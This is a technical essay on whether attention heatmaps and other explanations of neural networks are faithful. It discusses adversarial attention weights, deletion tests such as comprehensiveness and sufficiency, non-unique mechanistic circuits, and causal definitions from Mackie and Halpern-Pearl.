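This is the kind of grade Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, and it can differ by model, task and group of inputs, but it measures how well an explanation predicts behaviour. GPT-5.2's swerve is good evidence against its stated principle, by the sound half of the model assumption. A high score is weaker evidence for an explanation, because an account of the wrong steps can predict the right outputs. For example, a description of mergesort correctly predicts the sorted list that quicksort produces.

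Testing directly whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning would require access to that reasoning. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that a deep network's reasoning process is inaccessible, so researchers rely on indirect tests, many of which involve faulty inferences. They advise other researchers to stop trying to improve scores on unreliable tests and to work on the tests first.

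### One requirement, many tests

The tests also give conflicting results. *What Makes a Good Explanation* observed in 2022 that researchers can formalize faithfulness in many ways, depending on how they alter the input and how they measure the effect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the tests all require an explanation to represent the model's behaviour accurately, but that this requirement is incomplete. Anyone applying it has to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results.

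They write every test in a common form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and x is the input. The score s(x) is how strongly the model supports the output in question, for example the probability of "positive". Each comparison ω is drawn from the distribution ν and gives an altered input x′. The rule ℓ uses s(x) and s(x′) to measure how well the model's response supports the explanation. The rule A combines these measurements into one number, usually their average.

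Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out test for classifiers with two outputs is an example. Each comparison deletes one word. The assessment pairs that word's attention weight with the change in the output, and Kendall's τ combines the pairs. Replacing τ with Pearson's r changes only A, but it can change the result greatly, as it did for the invented five-word review.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form and sorted them into three families. Each family tests a different claim about the heatmap for "loved this movie, good cast", in which "loved" and "good" have the highest weights.

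| Family | What the heatmap claims | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The weights reflect how much each word affects the score. | Altering a word with a high weight changes the score more than altering one with a low weight. |
| Dependence | The output depends on "loved" and "good". | Deleting both words lowers the score. |
| Retained support and invariance | "Loved" and "good" are enough to support the output. | The score stays high if only these two words remain, or if the other words change. |

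Comprehensiveness is the best-known test of dependence, and sufficiency is the best-known test of retained support. Shanklin and colleagues built a small example to show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The example has four features, described here as words. With all four words present, the score is 20. Deleting one word lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the word. Three explanations assign different importance to the four words, and each names its top two.

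| Importance of words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Error in predicting single deletions (lower is better) | Loss after deleting the top two (higher is better) | Loss after keeping only the top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The error is the average squared difference between the stated importance of a word and the drop in score when it is deleted. The first explanation is perfect by this measure, which is a form of correspondence, but it is the worst of the three explanations on the other two measures. Word 1 matters a lot when the other three words are present, but words 1 and 2 alone score only 1, while words 3 and 4 alone score 6. If the words contributed independently, an explanation that stated each word's contribution correctly would come first, or tie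 for first, on all three measures. The measures disagree here because the words interact, which the linearity assumption rules out.

The example proves that the tests measure different things. Since Shanklin and colleagues chose the scores by hand, it does not show how often the tests disagree about trained networks.

### What a heatmap leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues reject two explanations for why the tests they reconstructed disagree: that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, and that some tests measure an agreed quantity badly. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which can be judged only against a definite claim. A list of importance scores or a set of highlighted words does not specify what it claims, so the explanation's purpose has to determine the claim. They apply this argument to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse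 credit. Jacovi and Goldberg had moved in the same direction by 2021, when, as Shanklin and colleagues report, they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it.

Attention weights specify even less than other importance scores about how the output should change when a word is deleted. They sum to 1, so they cannot predict the size of the change. Suppose that deleting "loved", which has a weight of 0.54, lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.90. A test that compares 0.54 directly with the drop of 0.05 will find a large error even if the heatmap ranks all the words correctly, while a test based on correlation will not.

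Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the verdict. In "dull start, but I loved it", a network might give "dull" a high weight even though deleting it makes the positive verdict more certain. That weight fails tests of dependence that count only a fall in the score as support for the explanation, but passes those that count any large change. The right test depends on whether dark shading in a heatmap is supposed to mean that a word supported the verdict or that it made a difference in either direction, and papers that present heatmaps have seldom specified which.

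This is the most useful part of the framework for the attention dispute, because it turns "is the heatmap faithful?" into several questions that experiments can answer. The argument that researchers share a single idea of faithfulness is less secure. Shanklin and colleagues include only tests of behaviour, which keep the model fixed, change the input and measure the resulting scores, so they could hardly have found a disagreement about whether behaviour is what matters. They acknowledge that a rival account might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to the explanations and tests they studied.

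The central experiments of 2019 fall outside these limits because both sides changed the model, not the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition allows such experiments because it refers to the reasoning process. Quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list, so a test based only on outputs would give any explanation the same grade for both, including the explanation that the program compared 4 with 2.

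## If different attention weights give the same output, is the original explanation refuted?

Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights within one trained network, while Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new networks to attend differently. Both searches succeeded to some extent, as Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) agreed in their joint talk looking back on the dispute, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* What such weights show about the original heatmap depends on whether they come from the same network and on what readers take the heatmap to mean.

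### Other weights in the same network

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights across positions 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. The median change was 0.006 for the "waste of time" review and just as small for many other texts, even some in which a single word had a very high weight.

Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial attention. The search adjusts several sets of weights at once to increase the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of each set from the original and from the other sets. It heavily penalizes any set that changes the output by more than the permitted total variation distance (TVD), which is 0.01 for classification. For each text, they report the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within this limit.

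For many texts this was close to the maximum of 0.69, so the new weights lay on almost entirely different words. Such weights were rarer when one word had most of the original weight, but the trend was weak. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Very different weights usually changed the output when the network had found diabetes, but usually did not when it had found none. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are such strong evidence of diabetes that the prediction drops if the network attends to anything else.

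Some adversarial weights are less odd than those on "was". In one question-answering example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The adversarial weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversarial weights in such examples fall on another occurrence of the right answer, which they find unsurprising. But a user would care which occurrence gets the weight, because only the sentence about Sandra justifies the answer.

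### Why they are easy to find

In the LSTM classifier, the output depends on the weighted average of θ · hₜ, the push that each hidden state gives the output. Suppose a text has three words whose hidden states push by 4, 1 and −2. Two different sets of weights give the same average:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 4 | 1 | −2 | |
| Original weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
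| Weight × push | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Other weight | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × push | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.9 |

Either way, the probability of "positive" is σ(1.9) ≈ 0.87. (Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but it can come as close as one likes.) These are two members of a whole family. Any weights of the form

(0.5 − s, 0.3 + 2s, 0.2 − s),  with s between −0.15 and 0.2

sum to 1 and give an average of 1.9. At one end of the range word 2 has no weight at all, and at the other it has 0.7, the largest of the three.

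A text with T words has T weights, and to keep the output unchanged they only have to sum to 1 and give the same weighted average. In general, this lets the weights vary in T − 2 dimensions. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so its weights can change in 177 independent directions without changing the output, as long as none becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this point without the algebra. They argued that when a network reduces 179 numbers to one, it is no surprise that someone who may choose new weights separately for each text can find different ones that give the same output.

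Allowing the output to change by 0.01 lets the adversarial weights vary more, especially when the network is confident. An output of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6, but any average below about −3.9 keeps the output under 0.02, so the adversarial weights don't have to reproduce the original average even roughly.

The same arithmetic can account for the diabetes exception. Suppose that one word in a long summary pushes by 4 and every other position by −2. To get an average of 1.9, the network must give that word a weight of 0.65, since 4 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.35 = 1.9. Only the remaining 0.35 can move, so the JSD cannot exceed 0.35 × ln 2, or about 0.24. If the word is missing and every position pushes by −2, all weights give the same output and the JSD can reach its maximum. Real hidden states are less tidy, but Jain and Wallace found this pattern.

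Adversarial weights are easy to find largely because attention averages many numbers into one. Failing to find them is more informative, because it shows that the output depended on the network giving weight to particular positions. Most readers assume something close to this when they look at a heatmap.

### What do they refute?

A reader might take a heatmap that highlights "waste" to mean any of the following:

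- The network gave its largest weight to the hidden state at "waste".
- "Waste" mattered more to the output than any other word.
- Only "waste" mattered, so the network could not have reached this output by attending to other words.

Adversarial weights are irrelevant to the claim about the largest weight, because the network processed the review with its own weights, no matter what output other weights would have produced.

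The alternative attention weights refute the claim that only "waste" mattered, because the same network gives the same output for the same review with its attention on "was".

Whether adversarial weights cast doubt on the claim that "waste" mattered most depends on what "mattered" means. It could mean that the hidden state at "waste" contributed most to the sum that the network computed. Adversarial weights cannot refute this, because the network did not use them to compute that sum. In the three-word example, word 1 contributed 2.0 to the original total of 1.9, and no other set of weights changes that. But the example does show that a heatmap of the weights is a poor guide to contributions. With the alternative weights, word 2 has more than twice the weight of word 1 but contributes only 0.7, while word 1 contributes 1.2.

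"Mattered most" could also mean that the output depended on the network attending to "waste". Adversarial weights are direct evidence against this if overwriting the weights is a fair intervention, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute. In the "waste" review, even random weights would usually have given the same output.

Jain and Wallace drew a stronger conclusion, that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. But the two heatmaps belong to different calculations, one that the network performed and one that Jain and Wallace constructed. The hidden state at "waste" can be responsible for the result of the first, and the hidden state at "was" for the result of the second, without contradiction.

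The word "waste" may be responsible for both results, since the hidden state at "was" can also carry information about "waste". The small effect of shuffling is consistent with this, because if most hidden states already carry the negative sentiment, it hardly matters which ones the network averages. The mistake would then be to label a hidden state with a single word, which the original heatmap also does.

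Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation" is therefore correct about the hidden states. They add that the network could have used other weights but still selects a specific set, using a component trained for that purpose. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's talk, Jain had already agreed in a 2019 blog post that an output can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. Attention reveals at least which hidden states got the most weight, but it may not do the same for words.

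Jain and Wallace would prefer an exhaustive explanation to one that is merely sufficient, but attention weights do not distinguish the two. Suppose that "waste" and "boring" each have a weight of 0.5. Either word alone might be enough for the negative verdict, or both might be necessary. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. A user who wants every sufficient reason needs a different kind of display, even if no adversarial weights exist.

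### What Ross and colleagues required

Wiegreffe and Pinter trace the demand for a single explanation to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, whose definition of explanation contains no such demand. Ross and colleagues explained the same network with both input gradients and LIME, a method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, both methods picked out much the same words, though LIME picked fewer. Ross and colleagues did not conclude from this difference that either method was wrong.

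The methods disagreed on a dataset that combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours. The gradients highlighted the flower measurements, while LIME highlighted only one feature, from the tumour data. Ross and colleagues judged the gradients more faithful, because removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. They used evidence about the network to decide between the conflicting explanations, and did not treat the existence of a second explanation as evidence against the first.

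This is a better procedure than requiring exclusivity. Two heatmaps conflict only if the claims based on them cannot both be true of the same calculation. In that case, at least one heatmap is unfaithful, and experiments on the network may show which.

### Training a network to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted alternative weights that a trained network produces by itself. They first trained an ordinary network, b, and then an adversarial model, a, to minimize

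TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

over the training texts. The first term keeps the predictions of the two networks close together. The second rewards the adversarial model for attending differently, and λ sets the size of the reward. Because one set of learned numbers has to work for every text, the adversarial model has far less freedom than a search that starts afresh with each text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter compare their adversarial model with Jain and Wallace's search, using the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word. The adversarial model could not move as far from the original weights and left several words with weights above 0.1. With all three sets of weights, the review's predicted probability of being positive was above 0.998.

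Across whole datasets, the adversarial models imitated the originals well. The table shows the most accurate ones with an average JSD above 0.4. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the Anemia task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia in discharge summaries. The last column comes from networks trained with λ = 0, which rewards matching the original's predictions but not producing different attention weights.

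| Dataset | F1, ordinary network | F1, adversarial model | JSD between their weights | TVD between their outputs | TVD with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The last column matters because two separately trained networks never agree perfectly. On SST, the average TVD of 0.036 is above Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01, but a network with no incentive to attend differently was already 0.032 away from the original, so attending very differently added only 0.004. The increase was just as small on IMDb and Diabetes, and somewhat larger on Anemia.

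The effect of pushing the weights further apart depended on the dataset. On IMDb, an adversarial model with a JSD of 0.691, practically the maximum, still had an F1 score of 0.888. On Diabetes, a JSD of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690, below the 0.706 of a network that gives every position the same weight. Diabetes texts with a positive label were again the hardest to manipulate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the change in attention for each dataset. They acknowledge that most of the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but call its extent in Jain and Wallace's experiment "a considerable exaggeration", because weights chosen separately for each text diverged as much with far less effect on the output. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that very different weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed.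 For IMDb and SST, this is a modest correction, because trained networks can attend to very different positions and still predict almost equally well.

Jain and Wiegreffe's talk cites *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) as evidence that adversarial attention also exists for BERT, a transformer.

### How much do weights vary anyway?

We need to know how much attention varies when nobody tries to change it to judge whether a JSD is unusually large. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same LSTM classifier eight times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values, and compared the resulting attention weights.

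The weights hardly depended on the seed on SST, but they varied a great deal with it on Diabetes texts without the diagnosis. The large divergences that Jain and Wallace found on those texts are therefore weaker evidence of manipulation. The variation also undermines reading those heatmaps as facts about the task. If the highlighted words change with the seed, a hospital cannot infer from one network's heatmap which words in a summary are evidence against diabetes.

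The SST results show that stable weights need not be exclusive. Ordinary training led to similar weights across random seeds, but adversarial training produced very different weights while barely affecting the predictions. Ordinary training evidently favours certain weights even though accurate prediction does not require them. A researcher who checked only random seeds would wrongly conclude that the heatmap was close to the only one the network could have learned.

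Jain and Wiegreffe's talk gives two interpretations of a curve on which the outputs soon diverge, but doesn't choose between them. The divergence suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports using them as faithful explanations. But the differences in output are small and the variation between seeds is high, which doesn't support that use.

### Weights as guides for a simpler network

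Wiegreffe and Pinter had another reason to doubt that adversarial weights are equally good explanations. They also gave adversarial weights to the simple network that processes each word separately. If these were true alternatives, they argue, it should do as well with them as with the ordinary ones. These are the F1 scores, with the score of the adversarial model itself in the last column:

| Dataset | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, ordinary LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights | Adversarial model itself |
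|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |

On SST and IMDb, the adversarial weights were worse guides than equal weights. On Anemia, they were as good as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to a few informative words that an adversarial model can hardly avoid, and to adversarial weights that differed less from the originals than on the other datasets.

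Most of the adversarial models in this test differ from those in the previous table. Wiegreffe and Pinter used λ = 0.001 for all of them, which pushed the weights further from the original, to a JSD above 0.6 on every dataset except Anemia. On Diabetes, the adversarial model was much less accurate than the original, so the poor guidance from its weights is weak evidence about whether an equally accurate adversarial model exists. The IMDb result does not have this problem, because the adversarial model scored 0.905, slightly higher than the ordinary network.

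Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that adversarial weights reduce a model's understanding of the data, but nothing in the model's accuracy on IMDb suggests such a loss. A likelier explanation is that the adversarial LSTM attends to uninformative words, such as "was", whose hidden states contain information from the rest of the review. The simple network gets only the word itself and can do little with it.

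If so, the test measures whether the highlighted words are informative by themselves, which is useful to know because readers of a heatmap see only words. The result counts against treating the two heatmaps as equally good guides to the text. But it does not show that the adversarial weights misrepresent the adversarial model, which used those weights just as the ordinary model used its own.

### A rival explanation, or a different network?

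Models can reach the same predictions in different ways, as the sorting programs show, so an adversarial model cannot refute a heatmap of the original network.

The two heatmaps are competing explanations when the question is about the world rather than the model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. His example is choosing the best five of 30 variables to predict an outcome by linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and several may fit the data almost equally well while suggesting that different variables are important. Breiman also reported training a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and finding 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data.

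The regressions are competing accounts of one process, and the data do not favour any of them, so a researcher cannot tell from them which variables produce the outcome in nature. The researcher can still learn how a particular regression makes its predictions by reading its coefficients. The same distinction applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's ordinary and adversarial networks. Comparing them shows that the reviews do not determine where a network has to attend, but it leaves open how any one of the networks works.

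Ross and colleagues use this multiplicity when nobody knows in advance which reasons are the right ones. Their method trains a network, finds the inputs its output is most sensitive to, and trains another network with a penalty for relying on those inputs. Repeating this produces a series of classifiers that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them.

They tried it on images of handwritten digits to which they had added a grey patch. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The first network relied on the patch and classified only 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for a network trained on normal images. After one round of the method, the next network classified roughly 96% correctly. The method depends on each explanation being true of its own network, because the expert would have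 no choice to make if a second network's explanation refuted the first's.

### Is a mechanistic explanation unique?

The exclusivity requirement would be more reasonable if better methods than attention could meet it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations from mechanistic interpretability meet it. Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that people can understand and identify which parts of the network run it.

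Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They asked whether the usual tests would single out one such algorithm and one place in the network where it is carried out.

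They searched in two ways, following the two strategies that researchers use:

| Strategy | Test of an explanation | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the part first, then interpret it | The part, running without the rest of the network, computes XOR perfectly, and each neuron in it matches a logical operation. | 85 parts, with 535.8 interpretations each on average |
| Propose an algorithm first, then look for it | Changing the neurons assigned to a step of the algorithm has exactly the effect on the output that the algorithm predicts. | 159 ways to locate two candidate algorithms, with perfect matches for both |

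That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and Méloux and colleagues regard most of them as incompatible. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted part, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to locate an algorithm. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations.

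The result about algorithms is more damaging than the result about parts. A part that computes XOR by itself is *sufficient* for the behaviour, and 85 overlapping parts can all be sufficient, just as many sets of attention weights can all yield 0.87. These explanations conflict only if each includes the claim that the network uses this part and no other. The test of algorithms is stricter because it intervenes on the complete network. Two algorithms that pass it perfectly are harder to dismiss, although both may be true descriptions at a level where nothing in the network distinguishes them. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from physics: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities and make identical predictions.

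Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If it only has to predict or control what a network does, several explanations can serve equally well. For those who insist on a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough. They concede that tiny networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that passed the test.

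Exclusivity is an unreasonable condition for faithfulness because it would disqualify nearly every explanation of these networks, including those that predict the effect of every intervention tested. Attention heatmaps have never predicted these effects as well, and that distinguishes them from better explanations, most of which are not exclusive either.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, assumes that explanations are not unique and measures the practical consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices that analysts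 must make, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, meaning a part of the network that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

A fixed set of rules translated each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in many components of the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) in a few components of the late layers. Having all analysts use the same scoring method reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

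The circuits that different analysts found in Mahale's study were not interchangeable, because they did not behave alike. Their agreement in function, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, Mahale reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally distinct circuits that carry out the same computation. The circuits in Mahale's study were still not arbitrary, since circuits of equal size led to more consistent statements than random ones did. The study covers one model and one task.

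Mahale's result is a more serious objection to circuits than the existence of adversarial attention is to heatmaps. Many different explanations of a network can all be true, but when they conflict and the circuits behave differently, some of them are probably wrong. An analyst who has run only one analysis cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

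## Must the highlighted words be necessary for the output?

An explanation that is not exclusive may still have to meet what looks like a milder demand, that the output would have been different without the highlighted words. In the attention debate, "necessary" applies to three different things:

- An input word is necessary if deleting it from the text changes the output.
- An attention weight is necessary if setting it to zero changes the output while the text stays the same.
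- The attention component is necessary if networks without it predict less accurately.

### Deleting words

The standard measures for words come from a paper that Jain and Wallace helped to write. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They proposed two tests of whether a network relies on a rationale R:

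comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s(x) is the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for the text x. Removing a faithful rationale should lower this probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only the rationale should hardly lower it, so a *low* sufficiency score means the rationale is sufficient.

Two invented reviews show how the measures behave. The first contains "great" and "superb". The network gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive if either word is present, and 0.10 if neither is. The second contains "not" and "bad", and gets 0.90 if both words are present and 0.10 otherwise.

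| Review | Rationale | Score without the rationale | Score of the rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "superb" | "great" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "great", "superb" | both words | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| "not", "bad" | "not" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "not", "bad" | both words | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |

"Great" is sufficient but not necessary, and so is "superb". "Not" is necessary but not sufficient, and so is "bad".

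DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a test of whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction. The third row shows that this test can miss an omission, since "not" alone scores as high as "not" and "bad" together, although both words were needed. The sufficiency score of 0.80 reveals that "bad" is missing. For "great", only comprehensiveness reveals that "superb" is missing. A rationale therefore has to pass both tests, and it has to be short, because highlighting the entire review would also pass them.

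*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as measuring whether the highlighted tokens are "truly necessary". That is correct for the rationale as a whole but not for each word in it. "Great" and "superb" together score 0.85, although the network could have produced its output with either one removed.

### Overdetermined outputs

The positive verdict on the first review is overdetermined, because "great" and "superb" are each sufficient for it. A word is necessary exactly when the rest of the text is not sufficient without it. Call a sufficient rationale minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. As long as adding words never undoes the output, a minimal sufficient rationale is exclusive, meaning it is the only one, if and only if each of its words is necessary. "Not bad" is the only minimal sufficient rationale for its review, while the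 first review has two, "great" and "superb".

So requiring every highlighted word to be necessary amounts to requiring an exclusive explanation. This would rule out "great" as an explanation, even though that explanation contains nothing false.

Overdetermination also occurs outside film reviews. Shanklin and colleagues describe a lending model that adds a penalty if either of two factors in an application is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

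Large language models have a further source of redundancy, because they can often produce the same answer from either the input text or what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested several methods of selecting the sentences behind a model's output. For every method, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, which the paper attributes to the model's memory. When removal has a small effect, therefore, the model may have ignored the sentences, or it may have used them but been able to answer without them.

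### Causes that fail the but-for test

Lawyers call the demand for necessity the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. By this test, neither "great" nor "superb" caused the positive classification, because either word would have been enough without the other. This is hard to accept, since the classification depends only on those two words. Philosophers have long known about this problem and have tried to repair the test.

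Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

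"Great" is sufficient alone, so it is what Mackie calls "at least" an INUS condition, with "great or superb" as the full condition. But according to Mackie, when we say that A caused P, we usually also claim that no other sufficient condition was present, and here "superb" was another. Mackie admits that his analysis does not cover such cases. For example, if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, we would hesitate to say that either one caused his death. Mackie leaves us free to adopt a rule for such cases.

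Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed such a rule in 2001. It applies the but-for test under a hypothetical change to the circumstances. If "superb" were not in the review, deleting "great" would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, so "great" is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is "superb". It is difficult to decide which hypothetical changes to allow, because allowing too many makes irrelevant factors count as causes.

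*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows us to hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. "Superb" was in the review, so we may not remove it to test the other word. Neither word is then a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, because removing both changes the verdict but removing only one does not, and each word is *part of* that cause. In the "not bad" review, each word is a cause by itself. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two reviews, while the 2001 definition and a heatmap with two dark words do not.

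If we consider only the words and the output, a cause in this sense is a minimal set of words whose removal changes the output. So it seems more reasonable to require that every word highlighted in a heatmap belong to at least one such set. This requirement allows "great" to be highlighted but excludes words that make no difference in any combination.

Richard Wright's NESS test, an alternative from law, counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. "Great" passes because it is the only member of a sufficient set. Halpern (2008) proves in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl considered.

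### Which of two sufficient words did the work?

Sometimes one of two sufficient causes acts before the other. In a well-known example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, is clearly the cause, yet it fails the but-for test. Halpern gets the right result by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, so we may hold that fact fixed. If we do, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw.

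Attention weights can play the same role as these added variables. Suppose a network reads "great cast, superb script" and has no encoder, so each hidden state contains information about only its own word. The numbers are invented, and "push" means how strongly each hidden state moves the output towards "positive".

| | great | cast | superb | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3 | −2.2 | 3 | −2.2 |
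| Score | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Attention weight after deleting "great" | | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

The probability of "positive" is 0.95. It stays at 0.95 if we delete "superb", and also if we delete "great", because nearly all the weight then moves to "superb". Deleting both words lowers the probability to 0.10. Anyone who tested only deletions would conclude that the two words had the same role.

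If we now delete "great" but hold the weight on "superb" at its actual value of 0.018, the rest of the weight goes to "cast" and "script", and the probability falls to 0.11. "Great" is therefore a cause by itself, like Suzy's throw. Holding weights fixed does not make "superb" a cause by itself, since it was only a backup.

This favours attention, because the heatmap correctly shows which word the network used, and comparing outputs for shortened texts could not have shown it. But the argument depends on the network having no encoder. In an LSTM, the hidden state at "great" can also contain information about "superb", so a large weight there would not establish which word the network used.

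### How attention scores on the deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues applied their two measures to networks that combine BERT, an LSTM and a layer of attention. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, by LIME's importance scores and at random. Then they removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better).

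| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 774 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims against sources) | 327 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

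On movie reviews, the words with high attention weights preserved the prediction far better than random words did, but removing them weakened it only modestly. A long review with many words of praise would produce this pattern even if the network had relied on exactly the highlighted ones. A small drop after removal, or low comprehensiveness, is therefore weak evidence against a heatmap when taken alone.

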